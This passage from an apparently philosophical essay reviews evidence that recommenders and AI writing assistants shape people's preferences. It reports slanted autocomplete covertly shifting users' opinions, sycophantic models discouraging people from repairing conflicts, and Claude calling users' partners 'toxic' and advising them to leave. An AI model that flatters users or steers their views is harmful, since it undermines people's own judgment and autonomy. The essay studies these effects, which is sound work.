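Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-speaking users and focused on toxic posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. Google software classified a post as toxic if it was rude or abusive enough to be likely to drive people out of a discussion. In the first month, users with average feeds saw about 14 toxic posts, 27% fewer than users in the control group, who saw 19. The change was greatest for the fifth of users who had previously seen the largest share of such posts. They saw about half as many as similar users in the control group, who saw 38. The fifth who had seen the smallest share saw 13 instead of 10.

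Users also spent 35% less time on the app, about four and a half hours a month instead of seven. The people with the most toxic feeds beforehand viewed 23% fewer posts, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other apps.

The number of toxic posts that users shared fell by 20%, which was less than the fall in the number they viewed. Users with average feeds were 18% more likely than the control group to share a toxic post once they had seen it. They also searched more, but they do not appear to have been looking for the missing posts. The increase covered searches of every kind and was no larger among the people who had lost the most toxic content, and posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of those they viewed.

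Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drive most of what they do online. A formula for sharing makes the claim more precise:

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

Here p is the proportion of toxic posts that would suit the user's own taste, q is the proportion in her feed, and s is the proportion among the posts she shares. θ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the feed influences her. In Kalra's model, it influences her because she infers from it what people like her consider normal. Kalra estimates that a 1% fall in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, which corresponds to a θ of 0.16. If a user's taste is for 8% toxic posts and the proportion in her feed drops from 8% to 4%, the formula predicts that the proportion among the posts she shares will fall from 8% to about 7.2%.

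In one sense, this is strong evidence that preferences resist change, because people did not stop wanting the posts when the posts became scarcer. But the model assumes that the preference p never changes, and it estimates p from the feed each user had before the experiment. If the app had spent a year building up a user's taste for abuse, the model would treat that taste as one she had independently of the app. The average user in the sample had opened an account in 2022, so many had already received months of personalized recommendations when the experiment began.

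Suppose that after six months the video app replaced the man's feed of quarrelling chefs with an average one. He might share the few feuds he still came across, lose interest in everything else and move to another app, as TipTop's users did. That would show that he now has a firm taste for feuds, but not that he had one when he joined. A critic who thinks the app gave him a lasting preference would predict the same behaviour.

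The users who had seldom seen toxic posts offer a fairer test, because the exposure was mostly new to them. The experiment showed them three more toxic posts a month, and they did not share more of them. This counts against the idea that exposure easily creates a taste for abuse, though the increase was small.

Kalra also surveyed more than 8,000 users, mostly by telephone after the experiment had ended, and found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. This is one of the few measurements in this literature taken both away from the feed and after a delay. However, the survey could only rule out differences larger than about five percentage points. Switching on X's algorithm had effects of between 4.7 and 7.4 points on comparable questions, so the survey could have missed an effect from TipTop that was nearly as large. The users whose exposure to toxic content fell the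 most had also gone to other apps, where they may have found more of it.

### Watching more and liking more

Tastes are hard to study through political opinions, which depend heavily on beliefs about the world. Choosing what to watch on Netflix is closer to the bluegrass case. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how much people want to watch a title from how much Netflix's recommendation adds. They studied about two million US subscribers over five weeks in early 2025. In their model, a title's appeal to a person on a given day is the sum of how well it matches her current tastes, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and chance.

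The researchers tested the model with a randomised experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less, with about a million people in each group. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they watched.

Zielnicki and colleagues then compared two people. One is a subscriber to whom Netflix has chosen to recommend a title. The other is an average subscriber who gets no such recommendation. The first is much more likely to watch it, and the researchers divided the gap into three parts:

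- 51.3% is selection. Netflix recommends the title to people who were more likely to watch it anyway.
- 6.8% is exposure, the effect that recommending the title would have on an average subscriber.
- 41.9% is targeting, the extra effect that the recommendation has because it goes to people who respond to it more strongly than average.

Exposure still matters, since recommending a title to an average subscriber roughly triples the chance that she watches it. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 1 in 1,000 without a recommendation and 3 in 1,000 with one. If the average percentages applied to this title, the subscribers Netflix picks would have about a 16 in 1,000 chance of watching it without a recommendation and about a 30 in 1,000 chance with one.

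These percentages would look much the same whether Netflix had found a user's tastes or helped to create them, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear that recommenders find tastes more than they make them. They measure the effect of recommendations at one moment. The model infers a person's current tastes from what she has watched before, much of which Netflix recommended. If the homepage led her into Korean dramas last year, the model treats her this year as someone who likes them, and her viewing of the next one counts partly as selection.

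The recommendation bonus also mixes two effects. A recommendation can make someone notice a title, and it can persuade her that she will enjoy it. Zielnicki and colleagues cite an experiment on the film site MovieLens in which persuasion played a meaningful part. To that extent, the recommendation changes her beliefs about a film but not her taste in films.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Netflix experiment, run on 8.5 million subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix's engineers released. The improvements steered people away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles. People with the updated system watched 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

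Netflix asks viewers to give titles a thumbs up or down, which gave this experiment a rough measure of liking. People with the improved system gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but positive ratings fell slightly as a share of the titles they played. Aridor and colleagues think better recommendations led people to start a few extra titles that they cared about less, and judge that the average title suited them about as well as before. Both groups had personal recommendations throughout, and Netflix measured everything on its own service, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone's taste moved towards the middling titles.

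### Ratings that follow the prediction

Older experiments came closer to measuring liking. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to re-rate films while the site displayed its predicted rating for each one. The researchers had secretly raised or lowered some of the predictions. Users' new ratings moved towards the displayed prediction whether or not it was accurate. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported a similar result in 2013. They showed people a television programme along with a supposed prediction of how much each viewer would like it, and collected the viewers' ratings as soon as it ended. Viewers who had seen a higher prediction tended to give a higher rating.

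These experiments meet the third requirement better than any study of a platform, because people who saw different predictions judged the same programme. They also resemble the keyboard experiment, in which the last digits of a social security number influenced how much students would pay. Adomavicius and colleagues interpreted their result in the same way, with the prediction acting as an anchor while viewers were still constructing a preference.

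But a viewer's rating may not reflect how much she enjoyed the programme. If she is unsure whether a comedy deserves three stars or four, she may take the prediction as a hint about how to use the scale. The effect also depended on how reliable viewers thought the recommender was, which suggests that they treated the prediction as information. And because viewers rated the programme straight after watching it, the experiments cannot show whether anyone would have felt differently about it a month later. They show how a recommender could sway an undecided judgment, but not that it creates a taste.

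### A campaign that retrained the recommender

People can go on behaving differently for weeks after an intervention has ended even if the intervention did not change them. A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows why. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign in spring 2022 that was meant to help people sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. Between one and five in the morning, the platform ranked these videos slightly higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. Once one of the videos had appeared in a user's feed, the platform stopped boosting them for that user.

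Users eligible for the boost stayed up later. The researchers compared 100,000 of them with 100,000 users who were not eligible. Only 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. Yet during the campaign week the first group used the app 14.75% more in the small hours and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

The researchers think the system had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos, the kind of mistake described earlier, and that the reminders corrected it. In the following weeks the system recommended more of what celebrity fans tend to see, including about 4% more games, and less about books and cars. The closer a category was to celebrity content, the more its share tended to grow. Users also watched a larger proportion of what the app showed them, but that increase was spread widely and did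 not follow the same pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. Live streams, which the boosted feed did not include, gained no viewers.

Some of the results fit this explanation less well. Recommendations of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign week, much less than recommendations of games did. There is also only weak evidence that the effects were larger, as expected, among users the system was unsure about, because the differences between groups are small compared with their margins of error. The effect is also surprisingly large. The figures imply that, among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, one video of under thirty seconds raised late-night use by 93% that week. The researchers cannot fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform as a whole.

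If their explanation is right, the users' behaviour changed for two months because the platform's record of their tastes had changed, while the tastes themselves stayed the same. Similarly, the lasting change on X may have been in the list of accounts that people followed. A company could test this by restoring the profiles of half the affected users to what they were before the campaign. If only those users went back to their old bedtimes, the change was in the software, but if both groups kept staying up late, the users themselves had changed.

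### How far the evidence supports the second premise

The second premise is that AI systems influence how unsettled preferences get settled. None of the experiments meets all five requirements.

| Study | Random assignment | Measured away from the feed | Same options for everyone | Delay | Tastes separated from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes | Opinions only | In the survey | No | No |
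| Kalra | Yes | Attitudes only | In the survey | Attitudes only | No |
| Aridor and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Unintended Consequences* | Yes | No | No | Up to eight weeks | No |
| Rating experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The right-hand column, which matters most for the claim about basic preferences, is empty because no researcher here tested whether people had come to want something for itself or had only changed their minds about what it was like.

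Randomised experiments on several platforms show that recommenders influence what people choose, and the effects on viewing are sometimes large. The evidence that they influence opinions is good but narrower. It comes mainly from one platform in one summer, with support from the small effects of re-ranking. These experiments provide almost no direct evidence on whether recommenders produce lasting tastes like the one the bluegrass listener acquired.

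The results from X weakly support the premise. Most people have never had to decide whether inflation matters more to them than health care, and users' answers to questions like this changed, while their party loyalties, which many had held for decades, stayed the same. We would expect this pattern if a feed mainly influences matters that a person has not yet settled. But we would also expect it if the feed changed people's beliefs about current events, since those beliefs affect how people rank issues more readily than they affect party loyalty.

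The measured effects are small on average. But the experiments are less informative about the total effect of recommenders, because nearly all the participants, including those in the control groups, had already been using one. Only the people who had started on X's chronological feed resembled new users of a recommender, and they were the ones whose opinions changed.

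## Evidence from language models

A feed influences people by choosing what they see, but they still decide what to make of it and how to put that into words. A language model can do both of those things for them. Suppose the bluegrass listener uses a writing assistant to post about her new hobby. She types "I love bluegrass because" and pauses, and the assistant suggests "the songs tell honest stories about working people." That seems true enough, so she accepts it. Her post now gives a reason for her taste that the assistant wrote, and she may repeat it to the next person who asks.

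Accepting what other people or a machine say could change an opinion, a preference or a value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the land is only degraded scrubland, which changes his opinion about a fact. If he then supports the development for that reason, a derived preference has also changed, and a walk in the forest might change it back. His values have changed only if he knows what is growing there and now thinks economic needs should override protecting nature, in this case and in others.

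### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. In one group the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad. When writers paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared, and they could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

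People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people without one to argue for the position it favoured. Haste explains some of this, since those who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely. But even those who spent four to six minutes writing leaned towards its position, and most participants did not simply accept the suggested text. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

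In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way. Each shift was about 0.2 standard deviations, larger than the 0.12 that X's algorithm produced. However, these participants answered minutes after writing, and the researchers had chosen the topic partly because few people have entrenched views about it.

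Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had affected their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had believed before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have committed them to it. The assistants had slightly shifted these answers too, so some people may have misremembered their earlier opinions. Random assignment still makes the average effect credible, but the experiment cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

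A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, filled that gap. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, which had less effect than seeing the arguments while typing.

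In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before the participants wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while people who wrote alone did not move. The researchers warned some participants in advance that the assistant was biased and told others immediately after they wrote. Neither measure reduced the shift.

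Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, called this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If manipulation is hidden influence, as one account holds, that description fits the unwarned participants better than the warned ones, who knew about the slant but whose views shifted just as much. The warned participants may still not have noticed how the suggestions were affecting them, so the influence could have stayed partly hidden.

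Outside the laboratory, the influence may be unintended. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model can acquire a slant by accident, for example from its training text. An accidental slant would probably influence users in the same way as a deliberate one, but it would not count as manipulation on accounts that require intention. It also would not count on the account that a machine manipulates only if its tendency to bypass people's reasoning helps to explain its behaviour, because the model does not have the slant as a result of its effect on users. An accidentally slanted assistant is therefore a more realistic example of influence without manipulation than the carefully labelled playlist, although it might still count as manipulative on the view that manipulation is indifference to people's reasons.

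### Agreeing with each sentence

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, to find out how the suggestions work. Each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking as the suggestions appeared. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because this analysis reuses the earlier data, it helps explain the 2023 result but does not independently confirm it.

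People writing an opinion piece normally start by searching their memory for something to say. In these sessions, the assistant often offered a suggestion before writers had got far, and they began asking themselves whether they agreed with it instead of what they thought. If they agreed, or just didn't disagree, they tended to keep the suggestion and add an example from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant.

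The participants felt in control because they could reject or delete anything. They did control what they kept, but not which ideas the assistant suggested. Suppose a writer would agree, if asked, with four points in favour of social media and four against, all equally important to her. Writing alone, she thinks of two on each side and concludes that the benefits and harms are equal. With an assistant that is critical of social media, she reads three points against it before she has thought of any herself, agrees with all three, and adds one in favour. She concludes that social media does more harm than good, although she has accepted only points she would have agreed with beforehand.

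The session records fit this description. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because they spent much of the time reading and judging suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was associated with about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds even when counting only the words people typed themselves.

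Some of that link may come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continues whatever they have started. Someone who is already discussing addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and keeping up with friends.

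It is less clear why writing differently would change what people think afterwards. Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations to Dolan. People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and adjust their opinion to match. They may infer what they believe from what they wrote, much as the listener took a past play of a bluegrass track as a sign that she liked it. Or the arguments they have just read may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey.

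These explanations differ on how long the change should last. If opinions change only because the arguments are fresh in people's minds, the effect should fade as they remember other arguments. If people infer their opinions from their own essays, the effect could last longer, since they can reread the essay and friends may treat it as their position. That inference would also be construction, at least for someone who had no view before writing. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so they could not show which explanation is correct.

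### Wording, tastes and policies

People readily accept an AI's wording as an expression of their own opinion. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version based on the person's paragraph, their notes, or only a number showing how far they agreed with the proposal. The researchers asked participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to what they had written. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

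Readers who did not know which paragraphs came from an AI judged the AI-assisted writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they did not want an AI to make their opinions look more extreme. But warning a new group that this tends to happen had no reliable effect on how often people edited or preferred the AI's version.

The study shows that people adopt the wording, but not that they adopt the opinion. A writer who prefers the stronger paragraph may have found better words for something she already thought. She may never have had a view as definite as either version, in which case choosing the paragraph could help her form one. Or she may just like the prose and not have noticed that it states a stronger view than hers. Asking her the same question a month later, without showing her the paragraph, would help to distinguish these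 possibilities.

Among the writing experiments, the one most closely related to people's tastes is in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025). In it, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants received suggestions from GPT-4o, which the researchers had not instructed to favour any culture. Indians who wrote with the suggestions mentioned more Western things, including foods, and described Indian food and festivals more as an outsider would.

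Agarwal and colleagues measured what people wrote, although they describe this as a shift in preferences. A participant who needs to write 50 words about her favourite food might accept the assistant's suggestion of "pizza" because that is easier than explaining a regional dish to a stranger. She may still order the regional dish that evening. If she had to describe herself this way every week, the description might start to matter to her, but a single writing session cannot show that.

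The evidence for changed opinions is stronger, at least over the short term. All three experiments that surveyed people after they wrote with a slanted assistant found a shift towards its side, and the last one also surveyed the same people before they wrote. But Jakesch and Naaman worked on all three, so the later results do not independently confirm the first. Williams-Ceci's participants also changed how they evaluated policies, which people can prefer or oppose, but those preferences are probably derived in large part. Someone who turns against the death penalty after writing about wrongful convictions may care no more about justice than before. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, which suggests that new information was not the whole cause, but a familiar argument can also change a derived preference by becoming easier to recall.

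An experiment on personal conflicts gives a clearer example of a derived preference. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and others, who found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after interacting with a sycophantic model, one that flatters or agrees with its users. Someone who wants to apologise usually does so because she thinks she was partly at fault. If a chatbot convinces her that she wasn't, she may no longer want to apologise, even though she is just as committed to treating friends fairly. None of these experiments shows that anyone's values changed.

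### Bias that outlasts the advice

An assistant's influence would matter less if it ended when people stopped using the assistant. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether it does in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, and decided whether each showed a disease based on which colour was in the majority. Some participants also saw a label, supposedly from an AI, that was right for every kind of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong.

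In the second of three experiments, people who could see the labels misjudged 35% of those samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. Once the labels were gone, the first group still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for those who had worked alone. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the labels disappeared, although four in five participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

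The researchers also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The rule gave no answer for these, and the AI had never labelled one. People who had worked with the biased labels classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 for people who had worked alone. In the third experiment the averages were 3.7 and 2.7. These samples are the closest thing in the task to an unsettled preference, because nothing about them determined the answer. The AI's advice about other samples still influenced how people classified them.

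The comparison is limited because the participants were applying a rule about cells, not deciding what they wanted, and the advice came as a coloured label with no reasons attached. Vicente and Matute describe a long-term influence, but the unassisted phase began as soon as the assisted one ended, so some participants may just have taken a while to start looking carefully again. A doctor who uses a biased diagnostic tool for years might pick up its mistakes much more thoroughly, or might discover them when patients come back.

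### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied conversations in which no experimenter had chosen the topic or the slant. They examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

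A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Similarly, a doctor could distort the choices of a patient who relies on them for both information and medicine, but may never do so. The researchers separately looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting having sent a message that the assistant wrote.

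| Distortion | Where the potential comes from | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant could give the user false beliefs | It confirms her delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | She hands moral judgments over to it | She trusts only its ethical guidance | None detected |
| Action | She hands over decisions that depend on her values | It makes many of her decisions, in several parts of her life | 0.018% |

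Language models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect privacy. A smaller Claude model removed conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" would meet it unless the human chose "none".

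Severe potential was rare. The most common of the three kinds, the potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the rate was below 1%.

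Conversations that could distort users' value judgments were often about a partner or relative. Users asked whether they had been wrong or whether someone was manipulating them, and Claude called the other person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended leaving. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them. In the severe cases, some exchanges ran to more than a hundred messages, and some users decided to end a relationship based on what Claude had told them.

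In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Developers who train models on user ratings may therefore have an incentive to encourage such conversations, similar to the incentive for flattery described earlier. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that choosing its highest-scored answers changed the share of disempowering replies little. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but both the assistant and the people giving ratings may have changed over that time.

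That the researchers detected no actual distortion of value judgments in the main sample is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could count a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Someone who leaves her partner on Claude's advice and regrets it six months later has little reason to return to the old chat and say so. In the rated conversations, actual distortions of value judgments scored well below average, which the researchers attribute to the regret that such cases often contain. Distortions of belief scored above average, probably because people who still believe something false see no reason to complain.

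A successful change of values would be even harder to detect. Suppose a woman who used to put loyalty first asks an AI for verdicts over a year and gradually starts to put her own peace of mind first. By December her judgments fit her values again, so a classifier would find no conflict in a transcript from that month. She would be in the same position as Bob, who approves of conspiracy videos once they have converted him. The researchers recognise that people can lose themselves gradually without noticing, and that single conversations do not show effects that build up over time.

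Their definition also makes one form of production impossible to detect. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and they measure distortion against values a person already has. If nothing about the woman settled how much loyalty should weigh against peace of mind, Claude could help settle it without distorting anything. The constitutive reading of production is about such cases. Better transcripts would not help, because the problem comes from what the researchers set out to measure.

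The study has no comparison group either. Some people who asked Claude whether they had been wrong would otherwise have asked a sister, who might have been just as quick to call their boyfriend toxic.

### Following people over time

Randomised trials of sustained use can deal with some of these problems. Sharma and colleagues mention two from 2025, one by Hannah Rose Kirk and others and one by Lennart Luettgau and others. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to people's well-being. Luettgau's team found that people readily follow personal advice from an AI even though it does not make them better off. Kirk's team found that the effects of relationships with AI depend on dose and exposure. Jason Phang and others also ran a randomised trial of how using ChatGPT affects emotional well-being.

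Well-being is an indirect guide to what people want. If the disengaged lawyer takes a chatbot's advice to rent a studio and is no happier, she might have acquired a new ambition, or she might have tried out an old one and found it disappointing. People can also follow advice without coming to prefer what it recommends, as when someone takes a route that a navigation app suggests.

Researchers could test whether an assistant had changed a user's values by asking the user about subjects the assistant never discussed. If the man deciding about the forest has come to put economic needs above protecting nature, he should also judge a fishing quota or a new road differently. If he has only come to believe that the forest is scrubland, his other judgments should stay the same, and showing him the trees should reverse his view of the development. The researchers would need to test him some weeks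 after the assistance ended and compare him with people who had discussed the same questions with a neutral assistant or another person.

That test could miss some changes. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that decision-support tools can bias how people form values in one area of life while leaving their other values alone. For example, a teacher who marks essays with an AI for three years might come to value clear structure over originality in her students' work, and still love rambling novels. Her answers about fishing quotas would not reveal this change, so the researchers would have to ask her about essays unlike any that the tool had marked.

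People can also come to want the assistant itself. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence. Some users worried about running out of messages, and those in the severe cases asked for instructions on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the dependent users seemed to have nobody else to turn to. Loneliness could have brought them to Claude, so their messages cannot show whether using it created the want or met a need they already had.

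A randomised trial could tell these apart by measuring how much people want to keep using an assistant separately from how much they enjoy it. Each week, participants could rate their enjoyment of the conversations and name the smallest payment they would accept to go without the assistant the following week. If someone is discovering that she likes the assistant, the payment she names should rise until she knows what it is like and then level off. If it keeps rising while her enjoyment stays flat or falls, the assistant is creating a want that her enjoyment does not explain. She might still value the assistant for something useful, such as help with her tax return, so the researchers would also have to ask what she would miss.

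## How a description of a person can change what the person wants

In December, the bluegrass listener's music app sends her a year-end summary that calls her a "bluegrass traditionalist". She had been playing old and new bands without thinking about the difference, but she likes the phrase. By February she is searching for recordings from the 1940s and skipping anything with a drum kit. The app still suggests the same mix of old and new bands, so her new preference comes from the description rather than from what the app played her.

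The argument's fourth premise is that people's descriptions of themselves help to fix what they want, and that AI systems supply such descriptions. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. What a person wants depends partly on how she interprets herself.
2. AI systems produce classifications and descriptions of people.
3. People sometimes adopt these as interpretations of themselves.
4. So AI systems help to form what some people want.

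The conclusion follows only if people adopt descriptions that affect what they want. If a phone correctly tells its owner that he is left-handed, the description probably won't change what he wants. The philosophers Charles Taylor, Ian Hacking and Richard Moran, none of whom was writing about AI, explain how a description could change a person's wants.

### Putting a feeling into words

A man is irritable throughout a family dinner where his parents praise his sister's promotion. He thinks he is annoyed because she arrived late. On the way home, his wife says he sounds jealous. He sees that she is right, and his irritation turns into embarrassment. He had wanted his sister to apologise, but now he wants to ring her and congratulate her.

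Taylor thinks human feelings often work like this. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), he calls man "a self-interpreting animal", because what things mean to a person depends on how he interprets them. Someone who comes to see his guilt as baseless, or his love as self-deception, no longer has quite the same feeling. According to *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals*, Taylor holds that emotions involve "strong evaluation", his term for judging some wants as worthier than others. The man at the dinner thinks jealousy is beneath him, so recognising that he is jealous gives him a reason to want something else.

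Moran accepts that this happens but denies that words have any special power. Someone can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt, as an exercise, without changing his mind about who painted it. The man could say "I'm jealous" to placate his wife and go on feeling as he did. The feeling can change when he believes the description, because emotions are attitudes towards something. Annoyance is a response to a perceived offence, and he no longer thinks his sister committed one. An ulcer is not an attitude towards anything, so it stays the same when someone changes his mind about what it is.

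A description of a person can affect them even if it is false. Moran imagines two people who are grateful to a benefactor, one of whom sees gratitude as involving resentment. This person may be wrong about himself, but he will feel and act differently from the other, and nobody could describe his gratitude properly without mentioning what he thinks of it.

Some descriptions of a person do become true when the person believes them, and Moran notices that these are mostly unwelcome. A woman who comes to think she is ambivalent about her boyfriend is ambivalent, at least to that extent, because being wholehearted means having no such doubts, but thinking she is wholehearted does not make her so. If he is right, a chatbot that tells her she seems unsure about her boyfriend can make its remark partly true just by convincing her, which it could not do by telling her she seems devoted. This is a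 reason to look closely at conversations in which people ask Claude about their partners, though Moran adds that such ambivalence may be no more than a passing thought.

### Classifications that change the people in them

Once English had the word "foodie", people could apply it to themselves and start doing what foodies were supposed to do. When enough of them photographed their dinners, people came to associate the word with that habit. Hacking (2007) calls this the looping effect, the way a classification may interact with the people classified.

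Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality, which he discusses again in *Making up People* (2006), an essay for the London Review of Books. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy patients, who at first had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Therapists had started to draw out more personalities, and the larger number became part of the standard description of the condition, so later therapists looked for it. The public learned from television talk shows what such people were like. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with split personalities, as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

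Hacking separates two claims about the time before a condition like this was classified. The first is that nobody had it. The second is that it was not yet "a way to be a person", meaning that people did not experience themselves as having the condition or deal with their families and employers as people who had it. He accepts both claims about multiple personality but only the second about high-functioning autism. A few people in 1950 probably had the traits that doctors now describe, but none of them could live as a high-functioning autistic person, because neither they nor anyone around them had the concept.

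Unlike multiple personality, the categories inside a recommender usually have no name, and no clinics or experts to explain what they mean. Brown explains that a recommender finds on its own which similarities between users are useful for its predictions. It might, for example, group people who recently bought a novelty sweater. In 2018 Black users of Netflix complained that it seemed to be choosing films for them by race. Netflix replied that it does not ask for its users' race, so the system had apparently found some pattern that correlated with race.

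A listener can neither adopt nor resist a category she has never heard of. Hacking lists resistance among the forces that shape kinds of people. Gay people, for example, knew the classification that doctors and courts had imposed on them, so they were able to take back control of it. Recommenders therefore give less support to the second step than chatbots do, since a chatbot states its descriptions in words. But a recommender can complete the loop much faster than psychiatry, because it keeps learning from the behaviour of the people it has already sorted.

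### Finding out and making up one's mind

A nurse wonders whether she wants to move to Leeds. She could look for evidence about herself, such as having browsed flats there every night for a month. Or she could think about Leeds, including the job on offer, the rents and how far away her mother would be. Moran calls her question theoretical when she uses the evidence to discover a desire she already has, and deliberative when she forms a desire by thinking about Leeds. "I don't know what I want" can express either kind of uncertainty.

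Moran argues that when people ask themselves what they think or want, they first deliberate about what to think or want. If someone asks the nurse whether she thinks there will be a war, she considers the state of the world, not her past remarks. Desires fit this pattern less well, because she might discover a wish that she thinks foolish. But if she only observed her wants, as she might observe a patient's, she would know about them without having any say in them. Moran mentions Goethe's Young Werther, who studies his feelings closely but seldom asks whether they suit his situation.

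This makes the first step of the argument easier to understand. While a person is still making up her mind, interpreting what she feels is part of forming the desire, so a new interpretation can lead to a different desire. Descriptions should therefore matter most when their truth depends partly on what the person decides. *Track Thyself* (2024) considers both activity trackers and the profiling behind recommender systems as technological sources of self-knowledge. A resting heart rate of 58 doesn't depend on what the tracker's owner thinks of it, whereas whether the listener is a traditionalist depends partly on whether she decides to be one.

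Corbi (2007) objects that Moran's distinction keeps too much of the old picture of the mind as an inner scene that its owner inspects. He thinks much of what Moran describes as an interplay between observing and deciding happens within deliberation. That seems right about the nurse, whose evenings of looking at flats are already part of making up her mind. Other critics find Moran's picture too intellectual. People don't come to enjoy a banjo by deliberating, and a listener who wonders whether she likes a song just plays it again. Moran's account therefore supports the premise better for careers, relationships and commitments than for simple tastes.

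### Taking an algorithm's word for it

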